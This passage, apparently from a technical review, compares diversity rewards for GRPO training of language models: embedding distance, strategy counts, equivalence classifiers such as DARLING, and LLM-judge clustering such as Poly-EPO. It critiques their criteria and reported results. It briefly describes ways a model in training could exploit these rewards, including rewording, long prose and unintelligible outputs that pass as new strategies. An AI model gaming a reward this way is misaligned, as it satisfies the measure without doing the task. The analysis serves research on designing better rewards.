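*DRA-GRPO* also compares the two rules. With GRPO, average accuracy was 56.7% using the sum of cosines and 56.8% using a measure based on the log-determinant. With Dr. GRPO, the figures were 58.2% and 58.0%. These differences are too small to mean anything. The benchmarks scored one answer per problem, whereas the city test looked at the spread of 100 answers. Both results can be right, because the combining rule can change which answers a model gives without making its typical answer more accurate.

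### Adding a count or a formula check

Two further methods combine mean distance with something else. *SD-E²* (Mishra, Lukas and Lahlou, 2026) multiplies mean distance by a count of distinct strategies. It does this within a single response, where the model writes out several strategies in turn, each with its own result, before giving a final answer. The reward therefore encourages variety within a rollout, and GRPO then compares the rollouts as usual.

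The program goes through the strategies in order and keeps one only if its cosine with every strategy already kept is at most 0.80. The number kept is the count. The exploration score is

exploration score = number of distinct strategies × (1 − average cosine between strategies)

and the reward is a small multiple of this score, up to a cap. It applies only if none of the strategies reaches the correct result. Once one does, the response gets a fixed bonus instead, and there is no further credit for variety.

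If the four items in the earlier example were strategies in one failed response, the two identical pairs would score 2 × 0.667 = 1.33 and the evenly spread set would score 4 × 0.5 = 2. Multiplying by the count therefore keeps the duplicates from scoring higher, as they do under mean distance alone. But the count depends on a threshold, so a small change in similarity can change the score sharply. Four strategies with cosines of 0.79 score 4 × 0.21 = 0.84, but with cosines of 0.81 only the first one counts and the score is 0.19.

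The formula can also give a model that fails a problem more reward for writing one strategy than for writing two moderately different ones. A response with a single strategy has no pairs to average, so Mishra and colleagues set its dissimilarity to 1, which gives it a score of 1. Two strategies score higher only if their cosine similarity is below 0.5.

One of the paper's baselines helps isolate the effect of the embeddings by replacing the exploration score with a plain count of strategies and keeping the rest of the reward. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on GSM8K was 80.5% with the plain count and 82.0% with the embedding score. That is 20 more correct answers out of 1,319, and the confidence intervals overlap. The gain was 0.9 points on medical exam questions. It was larger on problems from past AIME contests, where accuracy rose from 9.9% to 13.3%, although the model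 wrote slightly fewer strategies per problem (2.6 against 2.7).

Mishra and colleagues also report that the trained model found 9.78 distinct strategies per GSM8K problem, but they count every complete strategy block, including repeats. Adding the exploration reward to rewards for correctness and format raised accuracy from 75.2% to 80.0%. The exploration reward includes the fixed bonus for a correct strategy, so the increase can't be attributed to embedding distance alone.

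Wan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *DSDR*, return to comparing whole rollouts and average two scores:

diversity of i = ½ × (average embedding distance + share of formulas found only in response i)

The distance is half the cosine distance, so both parts range from 0 to 1. The second part is the equational diversity that DIVER also uses. Wan and colleagues include it because two solutions can have similar embeddings but manipulate the symbols differently. They use the average distance rather than the distance to a single other response because one unusual rollout could make that distance unreliable. They argue this about the most distant response, but the argument applies equally to the nearest.

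Only correct rollouts receive the bonus, and Wan and colleagues give it a weight of 0.001. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the bonus is negligible. When all eight answers are correct, it is the only source of differences in reward, and GRPO magnifies those differences by dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose that seven correct responses have a diversity of 0.1 and the eighth has 0.3. Their rewards are 1.0001 and 1.0003, but their advantages are about −0.38 and +2.65, ignoring the small constant that implementations add to the denominator. The whole update then depends on the diversity measure, and it discourages seven correct answers. This helps if the eighth response uses a new method, but if only its wording is different, the update reinforces that wording.

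DSDR also uses the diversity score to distribute a second reward, giving the largest share to the most distinctive correct responses. This reward keeps the model from becoming too certain of each next token. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks over 16 attempts per problem. DAPO is a modified form of GRPO.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.7 | 39.6 |
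| DAPO | 32.1 | 40.2 |
| DSDR without the diversity reward | 31.4 | 43.8 |
| DSDR without the token-level reward | 34.9 | 41.2 |
| DSDR, complete | 36.8 | 46.8 |

These are the largest gains over a baseline among the embedding methods for GRPO described here, but they provide little evidence about embeddings in particular. The diversity reward contributed more in the smaller model and the token-level reward more in the larger one. Neither ablation separates the embedding half of the diversity score from the formula half, so much of the diversity reward's effect may come from the formulas.

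### What the vectors track

The main objection to these methods is that the differences between the vectors may mostly reflect length, tone and the proportion of prose to symbols. General-purpose encoders learn to recognise texts on the same subject, and eight solutions to one equation share their subject, numbers and usually final answer. In the group of eight, attempt 3 (long prose) might therefore lie farther from attempt 5 (almost all symbols) than a solution by factoring lies from one that uses the formula. Every combining rule would pass this error on to the reward.

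*DRA-GRPO* motivates its method with two correct solutions to a sequence problem that received nearly the same reward, 2.782 and 2.855, despite what the paper calls a profound semantic disparity. One solution is informal reasoning with corrections along the way, while the other sets up formal notation, derives the answer and checks it at the end. The solutions differ mainly in presentation, as attempts 1 to 5 do.

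*DRA-GRPO* also tests, for each prompt, whether the embedding distances between responses correlate with the differences in their rewards. For most prompts, it finds no significant correlation. This confirms that the ordinary reward does not measure whatever the embeddings capture, but the result would be the same if the embeddings captured only tone.

The usual reply is to swap the encoder, and the gains mostly survive. In *DRA-GRPO*, a different encoder lowered scores from 56.7% to 56.3% with GRPO and from 58.2% to 57.6% with Dr. GRPO, still above the baselines of 54.8% and 56.0%. Chen and colleagues tried three encoders on GSM8K, where pass@1 ranged from 76.3% to 77.4% and pass@10 from 90.4% to 91.2%. Mishra and colleagues also tried other encoders and advise choosing a new similarity threshold for each, since a cosine of 0.80 doesn't mean the same thing in every embedding space.

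Swapping the encoder shows that the results don't depend on one encoder's peculiarities. It is weak evidence against a bias towards topic and style, because the replacements are also general-purpose text encoders and may share it. A stronger test would use an encoder trained to recognise solution methods, or check the distances against pairs of solutions that people had labelled as using the same method or different ones.

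Another defence of embedding distance relies on ratings of the trained model's output. Wan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to rate the variety of 32 solutions per problem, considering meaning, logic and formulas, and it rated DSDR's solutions as more varied than DAPO's on all four benchmarks they tested. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini similarly and compared its judgements with people's on 18 prompts, where the two agreed in most cases. These ratings are better evidence than word counts that the outputs differ in substance. However, DSDR also uses a formula score and a token-level reward, which may have produced the variety.

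Long responses may exceed the encoder's input limit. *DRA-GRPO* uses an encoder that accepts 8,192 tokens. *DSDR* allows responses of up to 8,192 tokens on its larger models but uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which by default cuts off its input after 256 word pieces. Unless the training code splits up the text, the distance between two long solutions reflects only their openings. A solution that starts with the formula and later switches to factoring would then look like any other formula attempt.

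Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the embeddings limits their method, and suggest that a better measure would adapt to the kind of diversity each task needs. This limitation matters less when distinct answers have distinct subjects. An encoder built to recognise topics should easily distinguish a recommendation of Budapest from one of New Orleans, and the reward in the city test was meant to encourage recommendations of different cities.

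## The case for a trained equivalence classifier

Word counts and general-purpose encoders don't account for which differences matter for a given task. An *equivalence classifier* learns this from examples. People mark pairs of responses as the same or different, and a small neural network learns to predict how they would mark new pairs.

The main argument for a trained equivalence classifier is that it applies a human standard of distinctness fast enough to use during training. People couldn't label the 28 pairs in every group of eight responses while a model trains, but a small network can. The standard can also change with the task. If the labels treat paraphrases as the same, the classifier learns to ignore paraphrase, and labels made for mathematics can separate methods of solution. Because the classifier compares one pair at a time, its output for two responses doesn't depend on the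 rest of the group.

### Grouping answers by mutual entailment

An earlier form of this idea appears in *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which measures how unsure a language model is about a question. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. If each string counts separately, the entropy (a measure of how widely the probability is spread) is 0.94, and the model looks undecided. Merging the two Paris answers lowers the entropy to 0.33.

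Kuhn and colleagues merge two answers if each can be inferred from the other. To test this, they use a version of DeBERTa, a neural network for text, that was trained to classify the relation between two passages as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The result must be entailment in both directions. They give the network the question with each answer, because "Paris." on its own doesn't state anything. On 300 answers that they labelled by hand, this test was right 92.7% of the time for one question-answering dataset and 95.5% for another.

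Mutual entailment suits short factual answers, but in longer responses one extra detail is enough to break the inference in one direction. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives an example in which two accurate descriptions of heating ice fail the test because they order the information differently. A training reward based on mutual entailment would therefore encourage small additions, much as one based on n-gram counts encourages rewording.

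### NoveltyBench's criterion and labels

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee et al., 2025) judges whether responses are distinct by their usefulness to a reader instead of by sameness of meaning. It counts two responses as different if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other, and as *functionally equivalent* otherwise. Two stories with the same plot and different character names are equivalent, although they contradict each other on every name. The criterion depends on the request, because if the prompt asks for a name for a horse, the name is all that matters.

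To teach a classifier this criterion, Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of responses from a wide range of models. They trained a newer version of DeBERTa on 1,000 of the pairs and tested it on the other 100, where it agreed with the labels 79% of the time. An appendix puts the accuracy at 71.0%, but both passages give the same F1, a score computed as

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + errors)

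The reported value is 0.811. The formula gives this value with 21 errors and 45 true positives, but no whole number of true positives gives it with 29 errors, so the 79% figure is probably correct. With the same counts, always giving the more common verdict would have been right on at most 66 of the 100 pairs, so the classifier learned something from the labels. But the test is so small that the classifier's true accuracy could easily be 8 points higher or lower.

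The standard also seems to reflect one person's judgment, since the paper's list of contributions credits a single author, Susan Holm, with annotating the classifier's data. A second reader would surely disagree with some of her labels, especially on whether a user would benefit from a slightly different answer. Without a second set of labels, nobody can tell how many of the classifier's 21 errors are real mistakes and how many are close calls.

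The benchmark applies the classifier to ten responses per prompt and counts the resulting clusters. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct responses and the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B averaged 6.74. But the count does not measure quality, and on a combined score that credits each new response with its quality, the small model did worse than GPT-4o (2.81 against 3.27). A reward based on the classifier therefore needs a separate measure of quality.

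### DARLING's two classifiers

In September 2025, Li and colleagues, a group led from Meta's FAIR laboratory, turned this benchmark measure into a training reward. They call the method Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING).

The NoveltyBench classifier accepts at most 512 tokens, but a chat rollout in DARLING can have 1,024. Li and colleagues therefore used NoveltyBench's 1,000 training labels to train ModernBERT-base, whose limit of 8,192 tokens is enough for two complete rollouts. The new classifier was right on 78% of held-out pairs, about the same as the original and better than the proprietary language models they tried as judges.

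The classifier takes the two responses joined together, without the prompt, whereas the entailment test includes the question with each answer. The classifier therefore has to infer from the responses alone whether a changed name is incidental, as in a story, or the whole answer, as when the prompt asks for a name. The responses will often make this obvious, but not always.

The NoveltyBench labels cover open-ended chat, so a classifier trained on them doesn't learn to compare mathematical solutions. For mathematics, Li and colleagues collected solutions from eight models and asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct whether the two solutions in each pair used different strategies. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-Embedding-4B on Llama's answers to produce a second classifier, which agreed with Llama's labels on 89% of 200 held-out examples.

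The 89% measures agreement with another language model, so it cannot be compared with the 78%. If Llama confuses presentation with method, a classifier that copies it perfectly will do the same. In mathematics, people wrote the instructions but Llama gave the verdicts, so the argument from human judgement is weaker.

The instructions also set a finer criterion than "same method". Labellers should mark two solutions as "different" if they take clearly different approaches, such as algebra and geometry, or if they share a general approach but differ meaningfully in steps crucial to the solution. In the group of eight attempts at x² − 5x + 6 = 0, attempt 4 works out the discriminant first, while attempt 2 goes straight to (5 ± 1)/2. A labeller could defend either verdict on that pair.

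### From verdicts to a reward

DARLING's diversity score is the share of the other responses that the classifier judges distinct, as in the example of four programming jokes. But the paper's text defines the distance between two responses as the classifier's output, which is 1 when they are equivalent. Under that definition, the score would reward repetition, because the two "bug" jokes would score 1/3 and the two unlike anything else would score 0. The scores in the paper's figure are 2/3 and 1, so the distance must be 1 minus the classifier's output. Albalak and colleagues also subtract the output from 1 in the formula for their own comparison model.

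DARLING then multiplies the diversity score by the quality score. In mathematics, wrong answers have a quality score of 0, so they earn no reward for being different. Suppose the classifier puts all seven formula attempts, including the two failures, in one cluster and the one factoring attempt in another. The group's mean reward is then 0.214. DARLING subtracts this mean from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

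| Attempts | Quality | Diversity | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, correct (five) | 1 | 1/7 | 0.143 | −0.07 |
| Formula, wrong (two) | 0 | 1/7 | 0 | −0.21 |
| Factoring, correct (one) | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.79 |

The update strongly reinforces factoring. The five correct attempts that used the formula have rewards slightly below the group mean, so the update makes them a little less likely. If all eight attempts had used the formula, every diversity score would be 0, and so would every reward. The model would then learn nothing from the group, not even to prefer right answers to wrong ones.

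If the classifier mistakenly put attempt 3, the one in long prose, in its own cluster, that attempt would earn the same reward as factoring.

### Results in open-ended chat

Li and colleagues compared DARLING with the GRPO run that had cut the variety of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same chat prompts and reward model. Their baselines also include a GRPO variant from *Rewarding the Unlikely* that gives higher rewards to responses with a low probability under the model. The length-adjusted win rate in the table comes from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The writing score comes from EQ-Bench, a creative-writing test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge.

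| Training | Distinct responses (NoveltyBench) | Win rate | Writing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 5.28 | 31.9% | 636 |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% | 659 |
| GRPO favouring unlikely responses | 3.53 | 45.6% | 724 |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 905 |

DARLING kept the variety that GRPO removed, and its responses also won more comparisons. Training the 70-billion-parameter model with DARLING raised its distinct count from 2.95 to 4.26, whereas GRPO lowered it. The model's win rate was 80.4% with DARLING and 73.3% with GRPO.

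The distinct counts are weaker evidence than they look, because NoveltyBench's classifier and DARLING's classifier are different networks that learned from the same labels. Where those labels are wrong or idiosyncratic, a model trained on the reward can score higher on the benchmark without becoming more varied to another reader. The quality scores don't share this problem, but part of their improvement comes from DARLING also dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Quality also didn't rise everywhere. On the difficult mathematics and coding prompts of another benchmark, ArenaHard, DARLING won 31.1% of comparisons and GRPO won 33.9%, with overlapping error margins.

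The criterion is hard to apply, as some sample outputs show. In one example, the user asks for a single shop to buy a leather wallet from and says they don't need the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a long justification. Three shops instead of one is a clear gain, but Li and colleagues also consider the two Bellroy answers meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ. The user asked only for the name of a shop, so the second Bellroy answer adds nothing, and the two look equivalent by NoveltyBench's criterion.

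### Results in mathematics

In mathematics, a program checks the final answers, so the evidence doesn't depend on the classifier's labels. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 problems and tested it on four sets of competition problems, with 256 samples per problem.

| Benchmark | Problems | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, DARLING | pass@128, GRPO | pass@128, DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
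| OlympiadBench | 675 | 42.27 | 45.53 | 70.37 | 74.41 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 19.51 | 20.06 | 53.33 | 62.28 |
| BRUMO 2025 | 30 | 24.66 | 31.73 | 63.24 | 68.27 |
| HMMT 2025 | 30 | 7.14 | 10.32 | 26.72 | 39.19 |
| Average | | 23.40 | 26.91 | 53.42 | 61.04 |

DARLING did better on every benchmark, both with one attempt and with 128. The gain was about twice as large with 128 attempts, which we would expect if the model had kept more ways of approaching a problem. On HMMT, the hardest of the four, GRPO's pass@128 was no higher than the untrained model's 27.12, and DARLING's was 12 points above it.

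The average gives a contest of 30 problems the same weight as OlympiadBench, which has 675, so a few problems can change the average. The 12-point difference on HMMT is fewer than four problems. OlympiadBench is the least affected by a few problems, and its gains of 3.3 points at pass@1 and 4.0 at pass@128 correspond to about 22 and 27 problems.

The 14-billion-parameter model gained 10.2 points at pass@128. The paper's text reports a gain of 1.9 points at pass@1, but its results for individual benchmarks average 32.2 for GRPO and 36.1 for DARLING, a gain of 3.9.

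These results support rewarding variety among correct solutions. They also give some support to the classifier itself, since a reward based on unique four-word sequences brought a much smaller gain at pass@128 and none at pass@1. They don't show that the classifier distinguishes methods as a mathematician would, because Li and colleagues compared its labels only with Llama's.

### When pairwise verdicts conflict

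A classifier that looks at one pair at a time cannot guarantee that its verdicts are *transitive*, so A may match B and B match C while A and C differ. Such a conflict needn't even be a mistake. Take three more solutions to x² − 5x + 6 = 0:

- A applies the quadratic formula.
- B derives the quadratic formula by completing the square, then applies it.
- C completes the square directly, writing (x − 5/2)² = 1/4.

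A reader could reasonably match B with A, because both end by applying the formula, and match B with C, because both complete the square, yet judge A and C to be different. The program then has to turn these three verdicts into clusters, and several rules for doing this are in use.

Kuhn and colleagues compare each new answer with one member of every cluster, reasoning that equivalence of meaning is transitive. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) also relies on transitivity to avoid comparing every pair, and represents each cluster by its most probable answer. Zhang and colleagues compare each new response with a random member of each cluster and put it in the first cluster that matches. According to *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024), earlier methods admit an answer to a cluster if it matches at least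 one member. A stricter rule would require a match with every member.

The table shows what these rules do when the responses arrive in the order A, B, C. The scores are DARLING's diversity scores for a group of three.

| Rule | Clusters | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match any member | A, B and C together | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Match the first member | A and B; C alone | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
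| Match every member | A and B; C alone | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Match a random member | Either of the above, with equal chance | 0 or 1/2 | 0 or 1/2 | 0 or 1 |
| Average the verdicts without clustering | None | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The order of arrival also matters. If the responses arrive as C, B, A, the rule that requires a match with every member leaves A alone, which makes A the most distinct response. If B arrives first, the first-member rule groups all three together. Rollouts have no natural order, so these differences in reward are arbitrary.

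This does little harm in a benchmark, because averaging over 1,100 prompts smooths out the random choice of member. But a training reward goes to individual responses, and here C could earn either nothing or the maximum depending on which member is chosen. Averaging the verdicts directly avoids both the random choice and the dependence on order. DARLING's definition also describes this averaging, although the paper's figure computes the scores from clusters. The two methods give the same scores only when the verdicts are transitive.

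### How pair errors add up

The 78% accuracy is per pair, and a group of eight responses contains 28 pairs. If the accuracy carries over to training, about 28 × 0.22, or six, of the verdicts in each group will be wrong. If the errors were independent, all 28 verdicts would be right in only about one group in a thousand. The mathematics classifier has 89% agreement with Llama, so about three of its verdicts per group would differ from Llama's.

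The classifier's test accuracy may not carry over to training. The labelled pairs came from many models, while the rollouts in a group all come from one model and one prompt. Many pairs of rollouts may be near-copies and easy to match, but others may be harder than anything in the test set. The mixture also changes as training alters the model's output.

The effect of six wrong verdicts on the reward depends on the clustering rule. Suppose each verdict on the original eight attempts has an independent 22% chance of being wrong. If the program averages the verdicts, factoring's expected diversity score falls from 1 to 0.78, and a formula attempt's rises from 0.14 to 0.30. The gap between them shrinks by almost half, but factoring still scores higher on average.

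The errors matter far more when a match with any member is enough to join a cluster. A false match with any of the seven formula attempts would put the factoring attempt in their cluster, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.78⁷, or about 82%. In most groups, the only attempt with a different method would then earn no credit for it. If the formula attempts already form a single cluster, the random-member rule requires only one comparison for the factoring attempt, with a 22% chance of a false match.

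If the classifier's errors are independent, they largely cancel over thousands of groups, while the small advantage of a new method accumulates. Errors with a common cause accumulate too. If the classifier tends to mislabel long prose as a new method, most of its labels for attempt 3 will be wrong in the same direction, and training will reward long prose across many groups.

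## The case for clustering by a language-model judge

DARLING's mathematics classifier learned from a larger language model's labels. A more direct method is to have a general language model, called an *LLM judge*, group the rollouts during training. The judge receives all the rollouts for a prompt, along with written instructions about which differences matter, and returns a partition.

The main argument for a judge is that its criterion is written in ordinary sentences. A trainer who wants a different kind of variety can rewrite the instructions in an afternoon, whereas a new classifier needs new labels and another training run. The instructions can also refer to a solution's strategy, which NoveltyBench's human labels don't cover. For example, the quadratic formula and factoring appear many times in a large language model's training data, and the model can usually identify which one a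 solution uses.

Hu and colleagues' contrast between those two methods inspired the group of eight attempts. In January 2026, they built a training method on such a judge, called Uniqueness-Aware Reinforcement Learning, which shrinks a rollout's advantage more when its cluster is larger. In April 2026, *Poly-EPO*, by Orney, Hamid and colleagues at Stanford, introduced a method that rewards each set of rollouts as a whole for being both accurate and varied.

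### Writing the criterion

The two groups wrote different criteria for different tasks.

| Task | What separates two responses | What the judge should ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Hu and colleagues) | Completely distinct overall strategies | Sub-steps and implementation details |
| Physics (Hu and colleagues) | Different physical principles or modelling frameworks | Sub-steps, choice of coordinates, rearranged algebra |
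| Medicine (Hu and colleagues) | Different overall methods, under a classification that the judge devises | Sub-steps and implementation details |
| Mathematics (Orney and colleagues) | A different overall strategy, or a different method at any key step | Wording, tone, arithmetic slips, the final answer |
| Finding a solution to a polynomial equation (Orney and colleagues) | Different values of x or y | The method |

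In the last task, any pair (x, y) that satisfies an equation such as y = x² + 3x + 7 is correct, so the goal is to get different answers. A program could compare such pairs without a language model, but the example shows that the criterion can change a lot without affecting the rest of the training code.

For physics, Hu and colleagues add a worked example with four solutions. Two use conservation of energy, one adds up the forces and applies Newton's second law, and one uses the Lagrangian formulation, which derives the motion from kinetic minus potential energy. Their medical instructions are much vaguer. They ask the judge to group solutions by their most fundamental shared characteristics, but give no example of a medical strategy.

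The two criteria for mathematics could divide the eight attempts at x² − 5x + 6 = 0 differently. Under Hu and colleagues' instructions, the seven formula attempts form one cluster and the factoring attempt forms another. Orney and colleagues' criterion, like DARLING's, could also justify separating attempts 2 and 4, so the trainer has to choose how fine the clusters should be.

Fiction needs another criterion. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a judge identifies each story's genre, style, tone and named entities, and the diversity reward depends on these four features. The paper uses measures of wording and meaning only for evaluation, because a model could exploit them if they were rewards. Its criterion conflicts with NoveltyBench's, which doesn't count different character names as a difference between stories. A trainer who uses a judge can choose between the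 two criteria by editing a sentence in the judge's prompt.

### One partition for the whole group

A judge that reads the whole group doesn't need the extra clustering rule that NoveltyBench's pairwise classifier needs. In the earlier example, solution B resembled both A and C, but A and C differed from each other. A judge receives all three together and outputs one grouping, so its verdicts cannot conflict.

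Orney and colleagues make one call per prompt, in which the judge must give each response a short description of its strategy and a cluster number. Because each response gets exactly one number, the output defines a partition. The descriptions also let a person see why two responses were grouped together, although a language model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict.

Hu and colleagues describe a single call too, but the prompts in their appendix use three stages:

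1. A Qwen model reads the solutions, states its classification criteria and explains in prose which solutions belong together.
2. A second model, which they label "GPT/o3", extracts the groups from that text as a dictionary, such as group 1 containing solutions 1 and 5.
3. The second model converts the dictionary into a list of cluster numbers, one per solution.

The three stages let the judge reason freely before its answer has to fit a format. But each conversion can introduce errors, and the prompts include repeated reminders to check the number of solutions. A few lines of code could do the third step without that risk. According to the main text, the judge also sees the problem statement and several examples, but the mathematics prompt in the appendix has a slot only for the solutions and gives no examples.

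A consistent partition can still be wrong. In the A, B and C example, the partition hides the ambiguity about B without resolving it, and it might change if the solutions came in another order. Neither paper reports a test of this. The boundary between clusters may also shift from one group of solutions to the next, especially when the judge states new criteria each time, as in Hu and colleagues' first stage. If seven of eight solutions are nearly identical, a judge told to cluster them may split them over a detail that it would ignore in a more varied group. A pairwise classifier doesn't have this problem, because it compares only two solutions at a time.

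### Accuracy over many attempts

Hu and colleagues use larger judges from the same model family as the model in training because they expect such judges to reason and classify better. Their method section gives the example of a 32-billion-parameter judge for a 7-billion-parameter model. In the experiments, the judges for OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B had 32 billion parameters, but the judge for Qwen2.5-7B was Qwen2.5-72B.

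They trained with groups of eight on 8,523 of the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, along with 7,000 physics questions and 3,000 medical cases. They summarise the results with AUC@K, the average height of the pass@k curve from k = 1 to K. The table gives AUC@64 for Qwen2.5-7B. Their baseline, SimpleRL, is ordinary GRPO without a judge or a reward for rarity.

| Test | Questions | Before training | SimpleRL | Uniqueness-Aware RL |
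|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 60 | 0.131 | 0.116 | 0.160 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics | 856 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.138 |
| OlympiadBench, physics | 236 | 0.212 | 0.228 | 0.236 |
| MedCaseReasoning | 897 | 0.555 | 0.560 | 0.564 |

The gain over SimpleRL on AIME is the largest in the table, but it is fewer than three problems out of 60. The smaller gain of 0.026 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, is about 22 questions and is better evidence. The gains are about two questions in physics and about four in medicine. The figures have no error margins, so these last two gains could easily be noise.

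Hu and colleagues' method is also not quite the best at every sampling budget, although they describe it that way. On Humanity's Last Exam, its AUC@256 was 0.291, the same as before training, but its AUC@128 was higher (0.220 against 0.202), so the original model must have done better at the largest budgets. By the paper's formula, average accuracy between 128 and 256 attempts was about 38% before training and 36% after. The training improved accuracy at moderate budgets and reduced it less at high ones than SimpleRL did (SimpleRL's AUC@256 was 0.273), but it didn't expand the set of problems the model could eventually solve.

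With Qwen3-8B, the comparison includes two other methods meant to preserve exploration. On Humanity's Last Exam, Uniqueness-Aware RL reached an AUC@64 of 0.217, compared with 0.201 for DAPO and 0.205 for a method that concentrates training on the most uncertain tokens. Neither alternative measures distinctness, so this result supports rewarding distinct strategies but doesn't compare a judge with an encoder or a classifier.

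### A check against human solutions

Hu and colleagues also examined solutions by hand, because higher accuracy doesn't show that a model uses more methods. They chose 20 hard AIME problems and collected human solutions from textbooks, contest notes and websites, usually three to five for each problem. They merged solutions that shared a core plan to produce a list of known methods. They then drew 32 attempts per problem from Qwen2.5-7B before and after training, kept the correct ones and matched each to a known method. Coverage is the share of known methods that appear at least once.

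Coverage rose on only 4 of the 20 problems and tied on the rest. If training had no effect and each of the four differences was equally likely to go either way, the same model would lead on all four one time in eight. Hu and colleagues also compared the trained model only with the original model, not with SimpleRL, so ordinary GRPO might have produced the same increase. A model that solves a problem more often also has more correct attempts in which a second method can appear.

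The count also depends on what the researchers accepted as a separate method. One problem asks for the number of ways to colour the 12 unit segments of a 2 × 2 grid red or blue so that each small square has two sides of each colour. Coverage rose from one of four known methods to three. The three are a formulation with binary variables, a case analysis of the interior segments and a "trail" viewpoint that treats the red segments as paths. But in the paper's write-ups, all three solutions use the same five cases, based on the number of red interior segments, and the same sum (1 + 16 + 48 + 16 + 1 = 82). A judge following Hu and colleagues' own instructions to ignore sub-steps might well put them in one cluster.

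The geometry example is more convincing. The original model found two of the five known methods, and the trained model found all five, including one based on similar triangles and one that uses only trigonometry.

### Poly-EPO's rubric and diversity score

Orney and colleagues use a much smaller judge, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which is the same size as the model they train, Qwen3-4B-Base. They argue that the judge needn't be stronger than the model it judges, because sorting solutions by strategy is usually much easier than solving the problem. That seems plausible for school algebra but less so for the competition problems where variety matters most. Neither paper compares judges of different sizes on the same task.

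The rubric is detailed to make up for the judge's size. It distinguishes a *macro-strategy*, the overall framework of a solution, from a *micro-strategy*, the technique used at a key intermediate step. Two responses share a cluster only if they match on both throughout. The rubric also includes two worked examples, one of which has seven responses to a question about the smallest x for which |5x − 1| = |3x + 2|.

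| Responses | What they do | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 5 | Split the equation into a positive and a negative case (5 makes an arithmetic error) | 1 |
| 2 | Divides the number line where the expressions change sign | 2 |
| 4 | Squares both sides and solves the quadratic equation | 3 |
| 6 | Guesses | 100 |
| 7 | Random characters, then a computer search | 100 |

The example settles how to treat responses that use the same method but reach different answers, which caused trouble for the other measures. Response 5 stays in the same cluster as responses 1 and 3 even though its answer is different. By the same rule, the two failed attempts in the group of eight would join the other responses that use the quadratic formula.

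Cluster 100 is for responses that contain no real mathematical reasoning. Orney and colleagues added it because, during training, the model sometimes gave an answer without any steps or wrote unintelligible text. Without a special cluster, each piece of nonsense could look like a new strategy. The diversity score leaves cluster 100 out of its count:

diversity of a set = number of distinct clusters in the set / number of responses in the set

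A set containing responses 1, 2, 4 and 6 has three clusters among four responses, so it scores 0.75. A set containing three responses that use the same method and one guess scores 0.25.

Training draws eight rollouts per prompt and forms all 70 possible sets of four. Once the judge has labelled the eight rollouts, scoring a set only requires counting the clusters in it. In the x² − 5x + 6 = 0 group, half of the sets include the factoring attempt and score 0.5, and the rest score 0.25. If the judge puts attempt 4 in its own cluster because it works out the discriminant first, a set such as attempts 1, 2, 4 and 8 rises to 0.75. The reward can therefore rise when the judge interprets "key step" more finely, even if the responses stay the same.

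Poly-EPO multiplies each set's diversity score by the share of its responses that are correct. A set with only one strategy gets a diversity score of 0.25, so a group in which all eight responses use the quadratic formula can still train the model to favor right answers. DARLING's score would be zero for every response in that group. Orney and colleagues report better pass@k than GRPO, though the reward formula may account for much of that gain.

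### Agreement with human readers

Neither Hu and colleagues nor Orney and colleagues report how often their judges' clusters match those of human readers. The best evidence on this comes from a later study of diversity in mathematics. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, call two correct solutions different if they diverge meaningfully in at least one of three ways:

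- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- the way the solution sets up the problem, such as an auxiliary function or direct substitution
- the viewpoint, such as geometry with or without coordinates

Seventeen people with engineering-related degrees applied this definition to 80 pairs of solutions, with two people labelling each pair. The two labellers agreed on 64 pairs (80%), and the researchers settled the other 16. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, matched the resulting labels on 85% of the pairs.

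This average combines two very different results. On the 64 pairs where the people agreed, the judge disagreed with them only twice. It must therefore have disagreed with the researchers' decision on about 10 of the other 16, which is no better than guessing. A strong judge can apply a written criterion almost perfectly to clear cases. Unclear cases may have no right answer, since people reading the same definition also disagreed about them.

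These figures are for GPT-5.2 and may not carry over to a 4-billion-parameter judge. Lee and colleagues also used their judge under easier conditions than training provides. They gave it only correct solutions, and for their main analyses kept only problems for which they found at least three distinct correct approaches. A training run also includes problems with only one natural approach, where a judge may find differences that don't matter.

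Written instructions also don't fix the measure completely, because two models may apply them differently. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, point out that replacing the judge can change the score of the same responses. Hu and colleagues used a different judge for each model family, so "strategy" may have meant something slightly different in each of their experiments. Lee and colleagues tested for this by using Claude Sonnet 5 to repeat the steps that had depended on GPT-5.2, and all their conclusions held. That is reassuring about comparisons averaged over many problems, but a training reward depends on the verdict for each group.

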